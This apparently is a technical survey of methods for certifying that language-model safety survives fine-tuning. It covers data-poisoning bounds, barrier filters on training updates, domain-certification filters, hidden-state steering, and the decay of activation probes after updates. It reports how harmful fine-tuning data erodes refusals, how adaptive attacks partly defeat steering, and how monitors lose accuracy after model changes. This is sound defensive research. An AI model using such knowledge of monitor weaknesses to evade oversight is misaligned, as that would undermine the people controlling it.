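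Without that assumption, the guarantee for a single draw is much weaker. If the noisy model fails 9.2% of the time on average over all draws, as many as 18% of draws could produce a model that fails at least half the time. The developer could test the model after drawing the noise and redraw if it did badly, but the test would only be evidence about that one model, so the developer would need to repeat it after every update.

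## Can one bound every set of weights that a training run could reach?

The methods in the previous section choose a region, then force training to stay inside it. A developer could instead leave the training rule unchanged and calculate the run's *reachable set*, which is the set of all weights the run could arrive at. If every member of this set has the behavioural property, the behaviour survives the run.

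Abstract Gradient Training, a method by Sosnin and colleagues, computes a set of weights that must contain the result of training on any dataset within stated limits. This helps when some of the data is uncertain, for instance because a few contributors may be malicious or may later ask the developer to delete their data. A developer who knows the training data exactly can instead run the training and test the resulting model.

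Everything except the data has to stay fixed: the starting weights, the order of the examples, the step size, the batch size and the number of steps. If the developer reshuffles the data, the certificate no longer applies. Sosnin and colleagues say they could relax these conditions, but the bounds would be looser and take longer to compute.

### One step of the calculation

The simplest version gives each weight an interval. At the start every interval is a single number, since the developer knows the starting weights. Each training step then goes as follows:

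1. For each example in the batch, bound the network's output for every setting of the weights in the current box.
2. Work backwards through the network, again with intervals, to bound the gradient that the example produces for each weight.
3. Combine these into bounds on the batch's average gradient, allowing for the permitted changes to the data.
4. Subtract the step size times the highest gradient from the lower end of each weight's interval, and the step size times the lowest gradient from the upper end.

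The third step depends on how the data may change. Suppose a batch has four examples, and their gradients for one weight are −1, 0, 2 and 3.

| Permitted change | Lowest average gradient | Highest average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Edit one example, shifting its gradient by up to 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Remove one example | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| Replace one example with anything | −0.5 | 2 |

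The last row assumes that training *clips* each example's gradient to between −3 and 3. Without clipping, one example could have an arbitrarily large gradient, so no finite bound would exist. *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training* (2024), a forerunner of the method, counts added and removed examples separately.

The calculation picks the worst examples for each weight separately, although a real attacker would have to choose the same examples for all of them. It also resets the limit for every batch. Both shortcuts enlarge the box, so the result is still sound. The interval version usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training.

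### Why the box keeps growing

Consider a model with one weight w, which starts at 0. The gradient is w − y, where y is a number from the data that can be anything from 1 to 1.2 and may differ at each step. With a step size of 0.5, the update is

w(next) = w − 0.5(w − y) = 0.5w + 0.5y

After one step, w is between 0.5 and 0.6. The right-hand form of the update shows that after two steps it is between 0.75 and 0.90. Interval arithmetic works from the middle form, in which w appears twice, and gives a wider range of 0.70 to 0.95. It gets the lower end by taking w as 0.5 where it first appears and 0.6 where it appears again, and the upper end by doing the reverse.

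| Step | Exact range | Interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.75 to 0.90 | 0.70 to 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.88 to 1.05 | 0.73 to 1.20 |
| 4 | 0.94 to 1.13 | 0.63 to 1.44 |
| 10 | 1.00 to 1.20 | −4.57 to 6.77 |

The width of the exact range tends to 0.2, but the interval grows without limit, because each step multiplies its width by 1.5 and adds 0.1. Smaller steps don't help, because training then takes more of them. With a step size of 0.01, the interval is about 4,200 wide after 1,000 steps.

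*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) removes the double counting by bounding each step exactly. It treats the whole step as an optimisation problem and uses a solver to find the lowest and highest value of each new weight. Intervals can then shrink as well as grow. In the example above, this gives the exact range at every step.

They argue that exact steps prevent divergence when the loss is convex, and they saw no divergence in their experiments. But the argument has a gap, because the method still puts a box around the weights after each step. Suppose a model has three weights on strongly correlated inputs, and the new first weight is 0.9w1 − 0.09w2 − 0.09w3 plus a term from the data, with the same pattern for the other two. Any two runs on the same data get closer at every step. But if each weight has an interval of width 1, the exact interval for the new first weight has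 width 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 1.08. The box grows by 8% per step because it includes combinations of weights that no real run would produce.

### Bounding the whole run at once

A solver can avoid this loss by treating the entire run as one problem. Sosnin and colleagues do this with mixed-integer programming, adding binary variables that record which examples change. They also try a linear version, which is easier to solve but less precise. It replaces each product of two unknowns with linear bounds and lets the binary variables take fractional values.

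They compared the versions on a classifier with 10 weights, trained for 14 steps on 128 points, any one of which might have the wrong label. The table gives the total width over all the weights.

| Version | Width | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 339.7 | 2 seconds |
| Linear, whole run | 207.7 | 3 minutes |
| Exact, one step at a time | 198.5 | 5 minutes |
| Exact, five steps at a time | 52.2 | 15 hours |
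| Exact, whole run | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

Solving each training step exactly but separately loses most of the precision, because the solver does not carry over from one step to the next how the weights were related or which label was wrong. When the researchers tried every possible label flip, they found that each limit from the whole-run version was reached by some flip.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) adds the final test to the same problem, which makes the method complete as well as sound. Any solution the solver finds is a real dataset that does the damage, and so a counterexample. If time runs out, the solver's current bound is still a valid certificate. But the models are linear and trained on at most 320 examples. On a task with 100 examples, the solver could find the exact worst case within an hour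 only for five or fewer wrong labels. Earlier methods certified 0% accuracy in all of these experiments, partly because the datasets were so small.

### What the experiments certify

After the last step, the verifier calculates the certified accuracy of the final box, meaning the share of test examples that it can prove every model in the box classifies correctly.

Lorenz and colleagues let every training example change slightly. On a two-dimensional toy dataset, with changes of up to 0.01 in each number, they certified 81.4% accuracy, compared with 69.0% for the interval method of Sosnin and colleagues. With changes of up to 0.0001, the interval method certified slightly more, 83.8% against 83.3%. On a breast cancer dataset, changes of up to 0.01 reduced certified accuracy from 95% to 51%. They also trained a model on a health survey of 714 older adults, some of whom had skipped questions,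 and certified that 95.8% of test predictions would be the same whatever the missing answers were.

The larger experiments by Sosnin and colleagues all use intervals.

| Task | Part of the model that trains | Length of training |
|---|---|---|
| Household electricity use | A network with about 650 weights | One pass, about 200 steps with the largest batches |
| Handwritten digits | One linear layer | 3 steps |
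| Eye scans | The final dense layer | 2 passes |
| Steering a car | The dense layers | 2 passes |
| Film reviews | About 77,000 weights on top of GPT-2's embeddings | 3 steps |

For a model of electricity use, the bounds on error were still informative when every example in a batch of 10,000 could change slightly. The bounds were looser for wider and deeper networks and tighter for larger batches, where a fixed number of bad examples has less effect.

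In the eye-scan experiment, a model learned to recognise a new kind of abnormality from batches containing 3,000 scans of it. With 600 wrong labels per batch, certified accuracy fell to the model's accuracy before fine-tuning. With fewer wrong labels, the certificate guaranteed that fine-tuning had improved accuracy.

On handwritten digits, another method gave stronger guarantees than the interval bounds at every number of wrong labels tested. It trains 3,000 models on separate parts of the data and combines their votes, so one bad example can affect only one vote. The method took about 20 hours, while the interval bounds took a few seconds.

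Abstract Gradient Training has two other uses. The first is *unlearning*, in which a company removes someone's data from a model. If removing any n examples would leave a prediction unchanged, the company could keep answering that query while it processes up to n removal requests. Sosnin and colleagues show this only for a two-dimensional toy dataset, where the bounds were tighter for removal than for the other changes they compared.

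The other is *differential privacy*, which hides each person's contribution by adding noise to the model's answers. Less noise is needed when a prediction provably depends little on any small group of people. In tests that included the film reviews, the model stayed nearly as accurate as it was without noise, at privacy settings up to ten times stricter than the standard calculation allowed. In *Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extend this to models that predict numbers and to noise added during training. At strict privacy settings, their method beat the standard algorithm when both used the same batch size and step size, though they acknowledge that it applies to fewer models.

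### From reachable weights to lasting behaviour

To prove that a behaviour persists, the developer has to show that the reachable set lies inside a certified weight region. If both are boxes, like those that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compute, the developer only has to compare two intervals for each weight. The proof shows that training won't take the weights outside the region, so nothing needs to push them back. If people use the model while it trains, the reachable set has to be inside the region after every step, not only the last.

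Suppose the one-weight model behaves acceptably whenever w is at most 1.3. Interval arithmetic proves that the behaviour persists through three steps, but its upper bound on w reaches 1.44 at the fourth, so the proof fails. The exact range of w never goes above 1.2, so the behaviour persists through any number of steps.

A shorter proof uses an invariant set, the range from 0 to 1.2. If w is in this range, then 0.5w + 0.5y is between 0.5 and 1.2, so w stays in the range after every step. This one check covers training of any length, whereas a reachable set covers only the steps that someone has computed. It works because the data pulls w towards values between 1 and 1.2, all of which are acceptable. Fine-tuning data unrelated to refusals is not guaranteed to pull a model's weights towards acceptable values.

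### What is missing for language models

None of these experiments fine-tunes a language model's own layers. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, apply the method to more recent models, including Gemma-4-E2B and Qwen-3.5-2B, but again train only a classifier on top of them. They report that the bounds loosen as networks get deeper and training gets longer, and can become useless.

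The usual training recipe for language models makes this worse. Its loss function, cross-entropy, has loose interval bounds when there are more than two classes, and a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens. Sosnin and colleagues write that their approach works for any training rule based on gradients, but they present it for plain gradient descent. Adam, a popular alternative, divides by a running measure of the gradient's size. If the interval for that measure comes close to zero, the result could be almost anything. The exact methods need far too much computation. Lorenz and colleagues solve two optimisation problems per weight at each step, which would mean 16 billion problems per step for Llama-3.1-8B.

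Small errors also add up across so many weights. Suppose one step could move each of Qwen2.5-7B's 7 billion weights by up to 0.00001 in either direction. The reachable weights would then form a box whose corners are about 0.84 from the starting point. The smoothing guarantee in the previous section had already fallen to 0.5 at a distance of 0.0038.

Better bounds would solve only part of the problem, because some reachable models really are unsafe. Wang and colleagues found that training data with 5% harmful examples can be enough to make a model answer most harmful requests. If the permitted changes include replacing that much of the data with harmful examples, no sound method can certify that refusals survive. The developer would have to justify a much tighter limit on harmful examples, perhaps by screening the training data.

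### Data that nobody can bound in advance

In online learning, people who supply the data can watch the model and adapt. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) points out that attackers who adapt can do much more harm than those who must choose their changes before training starts, and computes certified limits on the damage. Interval bounds also cover adaptive attackers, because they assume the worst permitted data at every step. Adaptive attacks can therefore be bounded as long as some limit on the data holds.

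Open-ended online learning may have no such limit. Cursor can't list the requests its users will make next month, so there is no original dataset to measure changes against, and any training example is possible. Clipping still gives a finite box, because no weight can move further in one step than the step size times the clipping limit. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker use this kind of bound to cover every possible dataset. In one of their toy experiments, the step size is 0.05, the clipping limit is 0.1 and training lasts 200 steps, so no weight can move by more than 1. But the box grows with every step, and if training never ends, it eventually extends beyond any bounded region.

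In the one-weight example, if y can take any value, two steps with y = 2 take w from 0 to 1 and then to 1.5, past the limit of 1.3. The exact reachable set includes 1.5, so a more precise calculation would only confirm that the behaviour can fail.

A developer could keep the box small by restarting the calculation from the actual weights after each update. Each restart would give a guarantee for the next few steps. Over many restarts, though, the weights could move towards the edge of the certified region, until the next step might take them outside it. The developer would then have to stop training, reject some of the data or change the update.

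## Can each training step be corrected so that safety is kept?

At every step of fine-tuning, Entesari and Fazlyab check the ordinary weight update against a barrier condition and, if it fails, replace it with the nearest update that passes. A robot's safety filter works the same way, replacing a dangerous action with the nearest acceptable one. They write the barrier function directly from a list of safety examples, so nobody has to train or verify it.

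### Turning a count into a barrier

As before, at most a share α of the 5,000 listed safe answers may worsen by more than τ. In the main experiments, α is 5% and τ is 0.1. The amount by which an answer has worsened, Δ, is the rise in its negative log-probability since fine-tuning began.

Like accuracy, this count changes only in jumps, so gradient descent can't use it. Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with an upper bound that changes continuously. Each entry gets the score

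max(0, 1 + β(Δ − τ))

where β sets how steeply the score rises. An entry above τ scores more than 1 and no entry scores below 0, so the average score is never less than the share of entries above τ. The barrier function is

g(θ) = average score − α

and the constraint holds whenever g is at most zero.

In the experiments β is 10. With τ at 0.1, the score simplifies to 10Δ for entries that have got worse and zero for the rest, so g ≤ 0 means that the total worsening over the 5,000 entries is at most 25. For example, 250 entries could worsen by 0.1 each, or five could worsen by 5 each. This is much stricter than the count. The earlier update, which worsens 5% of the entries by 1.5, has g = 0.70 and fails badly. But with these settings g is itself a kind of average, and Entesari and Fazlyab set out to avoid averaging. Unlike an ordinary average, g doesn't let improvements on some entries make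 up for damage to others.

### The correction

Let d be the direction in which the weights move, so that the new weights are the old weights plus the step size times d. Ordinary fine-tuning uses d₀, the direction in which the task loss falls fastest. The filter requires

∇g · d ≤ −κg

The left side is the rate at which g rises along d, and κ is a positive constant. If g is well below zero, it may rise quickly. At zero it may not rise at all, and above zero it has to fall. When d₀ meets this condition, the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise the nearest direction that does is

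d = d₀ − λ∇g, where λ = (∇g · d₀ + κg) / |∇g|²

Suppose a model has two weights, with d₀ = (1, 1), ∇g = (1, 0), g = −0.1 and κ = 2. The ordinary direction raises g at a rate of 1, but the limit is 0.2. So λ is 0.8 and the corrected direction is (0.2, 1). The second weight has no immediate effect on g, so the correction doesn't change how it moves.

Control theorists already knew this rule, which Allibhoy and Cortés (2022) call the safe gradient flow in *Control-Barrier-Function-Based Design of Gradient Flows for Constrained Nonlinear Programming*. They prove that if the weights move continuously along the corrected direction, weights that start in the set where g ≤ 0 stay there, and weights that start just outside it approach it. The task loss never rises inside the set, so it works like a Lyapunov function for the training. The weights can stop only at points where, to first order, no small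 permitted move would lower the loss. With a single constraint, the proof needs ∇g to be non-zero on the boundary, as control barrier functions also require.

### Results with half as many harmful examples as task examples

Entesari and Fazlyab tested three models on three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), sorting news by topic (AG News) and solving school maths problems (GSM8K). They first gave each model safety training on the 5,000 safe answers, then fine-tuned it with LoRA on task data mixed with harmful examples, one for every two task examples.

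The table gives averages over three runs. "Harmful" is the share of 700 held-out harmful prompts that got a harmful answer. "Before" refers to the model after safety training but before fine-tuning.

| Model and task | Harmful, before | Harmful, no filter | Harmful, filter | Accuracy, no filter | Accuracy, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B, SST-2 | 35.0% | 54.6% | 34.0% | 97.3% | 95.7% |
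| Qwen-3.5-4B, GSM8K | 35.0% | 63.7% | 36.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, SST-2 | 54.6% | 67.0% | 53.9% | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, GSM8K | 54.6% | 68.1% | 54.8% | 30.0% | 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SST-2 | 78.6% | 91.0% | 77.6% | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 78.6% | 89.4% | 79.4% | 35.5% | 26.8% |

In every row, the filter kept the harmful share within about one percentage point of its starting value. Results on AG News were similar. The filter also compared well with seven other defences. On Qwen-3.5-4B and SST-2, SafeLoRA and AsFT came close to it, with harmful shares of 36.3% and 37.1%, while the other five ranged from 44.5% to 68.8%.

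The filter makes the model less accurate at maths. With it, Qwen-3.5-4B solved 26.7% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 63.3% without it. SafeLoRA and AsFT kept harm equally low on this task, but their accuracy was below 14%, worse than the model's 17% before fine-tuning. The filter was therefore the better compromise, but the loss of accuracy was still large. The large share of harmful data explains only part of this loss. When there were only 5% as many harmful examples as task examples, the model still reached only 39.5% with the filter, compared with 66.5% without it. The extra gradient also doubles the time per training step, from 137 to 282 milliseconds on this model.

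On SST-2, Entesari and Fazlyab varied the limit α from 1% to 20%, and the harmful share stayed between 30% and 32%. They call the method robust to this setting, but the result also suggests that the constraint doesn't control safety. If the limit determined how harmful the model became, making it 20 times looser should have made some difference. Perhaps the filter works mostly because every correction also gives the model a little safety training on the sampled examples. They also tried a simpler method that applies the constraint through an adjustable penalty, with no barrier condition. It did about as well on SST-2 (31.1% harmful, against 31.7% for the filter in that comparison) but worse on GSM8K (38.0% against 30.3%), so the barrier condition may still help.

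### Preserving a bad starting point

Safety training raised the share of prompts to which Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers from 55.3% to 78.6%. After fine-tuning with the filter, the share was 77.6%, which counts as a success because the constraint is relative to the starting model. Safety training also made Qwen-3.5-9B worse, raising its share from 43.4% to 54.6%. An invariant set around such a model keeps its behaviour from deteriorating further but does not make it safe.

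Entesari and Fazlyab tried starting from a safer model, using Antibody, a defence that changes both the safety training and the fine-tuning. After Antibody's safety training, Qwen-3.5-4B gave harmful answers to 20.4% of the prompts. When they then fine-tuned it with their own filter, the share rose to 37.8% on SST-2 and 34.7% on GSM8K. Antibody's own fine-tuning method did better on SST-2, at 27.3%, but worse on GSM8K, at 51.9%.

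Harm nearly doubled on SST-2 despite the filter. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest that the log-probability of the listed answers does not capture all of the extra safety, and that the limits needed retuning for the new starting point.

The log-probability could miss a loss of safety. Suppose a model responds to some request with the listed refusal 10% of the time, with other refusals 80% of the time, and with harmful help 10% of the time. If fine-tuning cuts the other refusals to 10% and raises harmful help to 80%, the listed refusal is as likely as before and Δ is zero. A real listed answer may be several sentences long and have a tiny probability, so the probabilities of other answers can change even more while Δ stays at zero. Entesari and Fazlyab propose that future work score the answers the model actually gives. That would fix this problem, but the developer would have to estimate g from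 random samples of answers.

### How training can cross the barrier

The invariance theorem is about continuous motion with exact values of g and ∇g. Real training moves in steps, and the effect of this is clearest with the setting used in the experiments, where κ is the inverse of the step size η. Multiplying the filter's condition by η gives

g + ∇g · (ηd) ≤ 0

The left side is the value that g would have after the step if g were linear. So the filter allows a single step to take this linear estimate all the way to the safety limit. *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (2026) uses a discrete-time condition in which the product of decay rate and step size has to lie between 0 and 1. For the filter, this product is exactly 1, which leaves no margin for the curvature of g.

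In the two-weight example, κ = 2 corresponds to a step size of 0.5, so the corrected step is (0.1, 0.5) and the linear prediction for g is exactly zero. But suppose that, starting from (0, 0),

g = w₁ + ½w₂² − 0.1

This has the value and gradient used in the example. After the step, g is 0.1 + 0.125 − 0.1 = 0.125, and the constraint no longer holds.

The damage is limited, because the filter pushes back on the next step. If the ordinary direction stays at (1, 1), g falls to about 0.011 and then 0.007. More generally, if ∇g changes by at most L per unit of distance, the filter's condition implies that after any step

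g ≤ ½L × (length of the step)²

The excess therefore doesn't build up over a long run, and with small steps it could be negligible. Guaranteeing this would require calculating L, which nobody has done for a language model. With the score used in the experiments, L may not exist, because the slope of the score jumps from 0 to 10 when an entry goes from better to worse. A smooth score, such as the exponential one that Entesari and Fazlyab also describe, would avoid that problem.

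Small batches are probably a bigger source of error. At each step the filter estimates g and ∇g from ten safety examples. If the model has become much worse on 5% of the list, about 60% of such batches contain none of the affected entries, so the filter can't take them into account when it corrects the update. Entesari and Fazlyab acknowledge that sampling noise can break the constraint and propose adding a buffer to g, but the settings they list for the experiments don't include one.

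The theorem also requires the weights to move along the corrected direction, but the paper lists AdamW, a version of Adam, as the optimiser for every method. Adam's first step moves every weight by about the same amount whatever the size of its gradient, which would turn (0.2, 1) back into (1, 1) and undo the correction. If the corrected direction goes through AdamW in the usual way, the barrier condition may not hold for the actual training step.

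It is therefore unclear whether the constraint held in these experiments. The paper reports harmful answers and task accuracy, but not how many of the 5,000 entries had worsened by more than 0.1 at the end. Running each final model once on the list would show whether it did.

### A guarantee for finite steps

Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show what it takes to keep the guarantee when training moves in steps. Their constraint is a limit on the expected total cost of a policy, and they allow for curvature by adding a term to the barrier condition:

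κg + ∇g · d + ½|d|² ≤ 0

Long moves now use up some of the room, whichever way they point. If g and ∇g are exact and the step size is below limits set by κ and L, a safe policy is guaranteed to stay safe after the step. In the two-weight example, the corrected direction becomes about (0.06, 0.53), and the same step size of 0.5 takes g to −0.036, compared with 0.125 in the linear version. Learning is slower, because the second weight moves only about half as far.

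A reinforcement learning program has to estimate g by trying out the policy. Mestres and colleagues calculate how many trials are enough for the next policy to be safe with probability at least 1 − 2δ. They tested the method on two simulated robots that had to get past five obstacles, with policies of about 800 and 8,000 weights. By the program's own estimates, 99.96% and 99.83% of the policies during training were safe, although the second robot usually started with an unsafe one. With a standard penalty-based method, between 2% and 85% were safe, depending on the robot and the initial penalty. An established method called CPO was almost as safe, at 99.88% and 99.72%, but its policies performed worse.

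*Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (2025), a follow-up by the same researchers, reuses data from earlier policies, handles several constraints and extends the guarantee to many steps. With one constraint, the chance that any policy in H steps is unsafe is at most 2Hδ. To be 99% sure that every policy in a run of 3,000 steps is safe, the developer would need a failure chance of about 1 in 300,000 at each step. The number of trials grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so reaching such a small failure chance takes relatively few extra trials.

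The number of weights matters much more, because the number of trials required grows slightly faster than the number of weights. With ten million trainable weights and δ = 1%, the formula for a single step gives about 400 million trials, even if the noise in the estimates is no larger than the safety margin. If training settles on the boundary of the safe set, the margin shrinks to zero and the required number of trials grows without limit. In their simulations, Mestres and colleagues found few violations even with ten trials per step, so the bound may be very cautious.

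A fixed list of safety examples is easier to handle because a developer can compute g and ∇g exactly by running all 5,000 entries at each step instead of sampling ten. Even without knowing L, the developer could compute g after each update and undo the update if g has become positive. This would guarantee the constraint only for the listed answers, up to rounding.

Other researchers are extending the safe gradient flow in ways that training may need. *Safe Feedback Optimization through Control Barrier Functions* (2026) combines it with barrier functions for a physical system's state, so that the system stays within its limits while the optimisation runs. *Accelerated Safe Gradient Flow* (2026) covers accelerated methods, which resemble the momentum used in common training rules. In separate work on language models, *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026) applies barrier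 conditions to the text as a model writes it, not to training.

### Keeping up with directions that turn

Springer and colleagues argue that defences based on gradients deal only with "the initial snapshot" of a problem that changes during training. This is a fair criticism of a projection calculated once from the original model, as in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026). The filter, however, recalculates ∇g from the current weights at every step, so the direction it treats as dangerous can change during training.

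The earlier example with a task weight a and a safety weight s shows the difference, again with a limit of 0.001 on the safety loss. At the start ∇g is zero, so the filter does nothing. As s approaches 0.045, the filter slows its growth and then holds it there, while a continues to grow.

In the modified example, where a fixed projection pushed the model off the safe curve, the filter wouldn't change the updates, because ordinary training keeps the safety loss at zero. Recomputing the correction therefore resolves the objection for the behaviour that g measures. Finite steps still leave the curvature error from the previous sections, but it is small if the steps are short and L is finite.

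It doesn't answer the objection for behaviour that g leaves out. If the first example had a third weight r that affected a request not on the list, and the task loss also fell when a and r grew together, training would increase r just as it increased s. The gradient of g would have no r component, so the filter would stop s at 0.045 but let r keep growing.

A developer might try to cover more requests by tracking a pattern inside the model that many refusals share. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) measures how far one such pattern in the model's internal signals, the "refusal direction", turns during fine-tuning, and adds a penalty to hold it steady. *RefusalGuard* (2026) re-estimates a cone of such directions at checkpoints and compares it with the original. A barrier function built on these signals could apply to requests that nobody listed. But its guarantee would cover only the signals,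 so the developer would still need evidence that the model keeps refusing as long as they stay in place.

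## What can be guaranteed without a proof about the changing weights?

A developer who can't prove anything about future weights may still be able to guarantee something about the deployed system. They could put a fixed filter around the model, monitor its internal signals while it runs, or test each new version before release. None of these methods restricts training, so each has to work however the next update changes the model.

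### A fixed filter around a changing model

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, consider chatbots that should discuss only one subject, such as medicine. Their method, VALID, uses two language models. The main model L is large and can write about anything. The guide model G is small and has been trained from scratch on the permitted subject only, so it gives very low probabilities to other text. For each prompt x, the system does the following:

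1. Draw an answer y from L.
2. Calculate the probability of y under L, given the prompt, and under G, which doesn't see the prompt.
3. Return y if L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), where N is the answer's length in tokens and k is a constant.
4. Otherwise try again, up to T draws in total, and then decline to answer.

The theorem states that for every prompt, including one written by an attacker, the system returns y with probability at most

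2^(kN) × T × G(y)

The proof is short. If y fails the test in step 3, the system never returns it. If y passes, each draw produces it with probability L(y|x), which is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), so the probability that the system returns y within T draws is at most T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

In an illustration by Emde and colleagues, L gives every token of an answer a probability of 0.1, while G gives each token 0.05 if the answer is on topic and 0.01 if it isn't. With k = 2, the test allows a ratio of up to 4 per token. The on-topic answer has a ratio of 2 and passes, and the off-topic answer has a ratio of 10 and fails. If the off-topic answer is ten tokens long and T is 1, the bound is about 10⁻¹⁴. An attacker whose prompt makes L more likely to give this answer only raises the ratio.

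The proof assumes nothing about how L was trained, so the bound still holds after any fine-tuning, even on harmful data, as long as G, k and T stay the same and step 2 uses the updated model's probabilities. A company could easily break that last condition by accident if it updated L but the filter still calculated probabilities with the old version. Then, if the new model always gives some forbidden answer that the old one almost never gave, that answer can pass the filter every time.

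Fine-tuning can still make the system useless. If it raises the probability L gives each on-topic token to 0.3, the ratio rises to 6 and the system rejects good answers too.

In the medical experiment, L was Llama-3-8B and G had 184 million weights. L alone scored 73.4% on a benchmark of medical questions. The score fell to 66.7% when Emde and colleagues required a bound of 10⁻⁵ for every answer on a list of off-topic answers, and to 47.7% when they required 10⁻¹⁰.

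Each bound applies to one exact sequence of tokens, so a harmful answer that can be worded in many ways may still be likely overall. An answer with ten places where any of ten words would do has 10¹⁰ versions. If the bound for each is 10⁻¹⁰, the system could still give one of them every time. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't add up the bounds over all forbidden answers. They suggest a bound of about 10⁻⁹ for a service that handles ten requests per second and can tolerate one off-topic answer a year. That is low enough for a single forbidden answer, but if the same bound applied to each of 1,000 answers, it would allow about 315 off-topic answers a year.

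A different test in step 3 could limit the total chance of a forbidden answer. If the test allowed a fixed ratio C for answers of every length, that total would be at most C × T times G's chance of giving a forbidden answer, which a developer could estimate by sampling from G. But a 50-token answer with a ratio of 2 per token would pass only if C were at least about 10¹⁵, which would make the bound useless in practice.

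### A better guide

In *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained model with about a billion weights to separate medical answers from others. They also retested the original guide. The table shows accuracy on the medical benchmark, where the unfiltered model scored 72.5% in their tests.

| Guide | Bound of 10⁻⁵ | Bound of 10⁻¹⁰ |
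|---|---|---|
| Original, as Emde and colleagues report | 66.7% | 47.7% |
| Original, as Zhang and colleagues report | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| Pretrained, trained to make off-topic text improbable | 65.5% | 45.1% |
| Pretrained, used as a classifier | 72.4% | 72.4% |

Zhang and colleagues don't explain why the original guide did so much worse when they tested it. The bound has to hold for the worst answer on a finite list, so a different list could change the result a lot.

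The classifier in the last row produces a score instead of a probability. The proof still works, because it needs only a fixed positive score and doesn't require the scores to add up to one. But this makes the method look much like an ordinary output filter. A filter that always blocks certain answers guarantees that users never see them, whatever happens to the model behind it. The hard part is recognising every bad answer, and fine-tuning can lead the model to write kinds of answer that nobody has tested the filter on.

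Zhang and colleagues tested filters on one difficult kind of bad answer, false medical claims written in a convincing medical style. They measured AUC, the chance that a filter ranks a random bad answer as worse than a random good one, so guessing scores 0.5. The classifier scored 0.924 and the original guide scored 0.801.

Both guides also evaluate the answer without the prompt. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year", which is fine if the user asked how often to file a tax return but not if they asked how often to shower. They say VALID probably can't align a model, only keep it from discussing other subjects. VALID suits a chatbot with a narrow purpose better than a general assistant, whose harmful chemistry answers may closely resemble its harmless ones.

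### Barriers on internal signals

A language model represents each token at each layer as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) place a barrier in the space of hidden states and leave the weights unchanged.

They first run the model on safe and harmful answers and record the hidden state at layer 20 for every token of each answer. They then train a small network b to be at least zero on states from safe answers and negative on states from harmful ones. As the model writes, its hidden state moves from h(t−1) to h(t). Call this move u. The method accepts the move if

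∇b(h(t)) · u ≥ −α b(h(t))

and otherwise replaces it with the nearest move that satisfies this condition. The constant α sets how strongly the method pushes back. This is the safety filter from control theory, with a hidden state in place of a robot's state.

Suppose the hidden state is a single number, b(h) = h, and α is 0.01, as in the main experiments. If the state moves from 0.5 to −0.3, the condition requires a move of at least +0.003, so the corrected state is 0.503. If it moves from −0.4 to −0.3, the move of +0.1 is already large enough, so the method makes no correction, although the state is still on the unsafe side.

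The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded and the accuracy on school maths problems, without and with steering. An adaptive attack optimises its prompts against the defended model.

| Model | Nine standard attacks | Adaptive attack | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% | 74.2% → 73.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% | 64.2% → 62.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 2% | 20.9% → 20.9% |
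| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% | 24.9% → 13.0% |

The near-perfect results in the first column are for attacks that Tran and colleagues also used to create the training data, though with different harmful requests. They did not use the adaptive attack in training, and it still succeeded against Gemma more than half the time. Stronger steering reduced that attack's success rate against Qwen to between 1% and 13%, but Qwen then refused 60% to 77% of harmless prompts in an over-refusal test.

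Tran and colleagues prove that the corrected move satisfies the barrier condition, and that the safe set is then invariant under a simplified model in which the next hidden state continues from the corrected one. A real transformer calculates the next token's state at layer 20 from the text and the layers below, so the correction affects that state only through the token the transformer outputs. Tran and colleagues describe their assumption as local and recheck the barrier at every token.

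The barrier is a trained classifier that nobody has verified. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the classifier matching the intended safety property, and they don't claim a worst-case guarantee about the text.

After fine-tuning, the method can still calculate a correction that satisfies the inequality. But b was trained to recognise unsafe states in the old model. If unsafe answers now produce states where b is positive, the steering will treat them as safe. Tran and colleagues kept the model's weights fixed, so other experiments are needed to measure how likely this is.

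### Does an old probe work on a new model?

A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads hidden states. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two models, froze the probes, updated the models and measured the change in the probes' AUC. The experiment covered 2,520 combinations of model, update, layer, property and training sample.

| Update | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
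|---|---|---|
| Rounding the weights to save memory | 1.9% of cases | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA fine-tuning of a rounded model | 53.75% | 13.75% |

How often the probes got worse depended heavily on the property they detect. Over all updates, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, 36% for probes that detect harmful requests, and 8% for probes that separate requests a model should refuse from harmless ones that resemble them.

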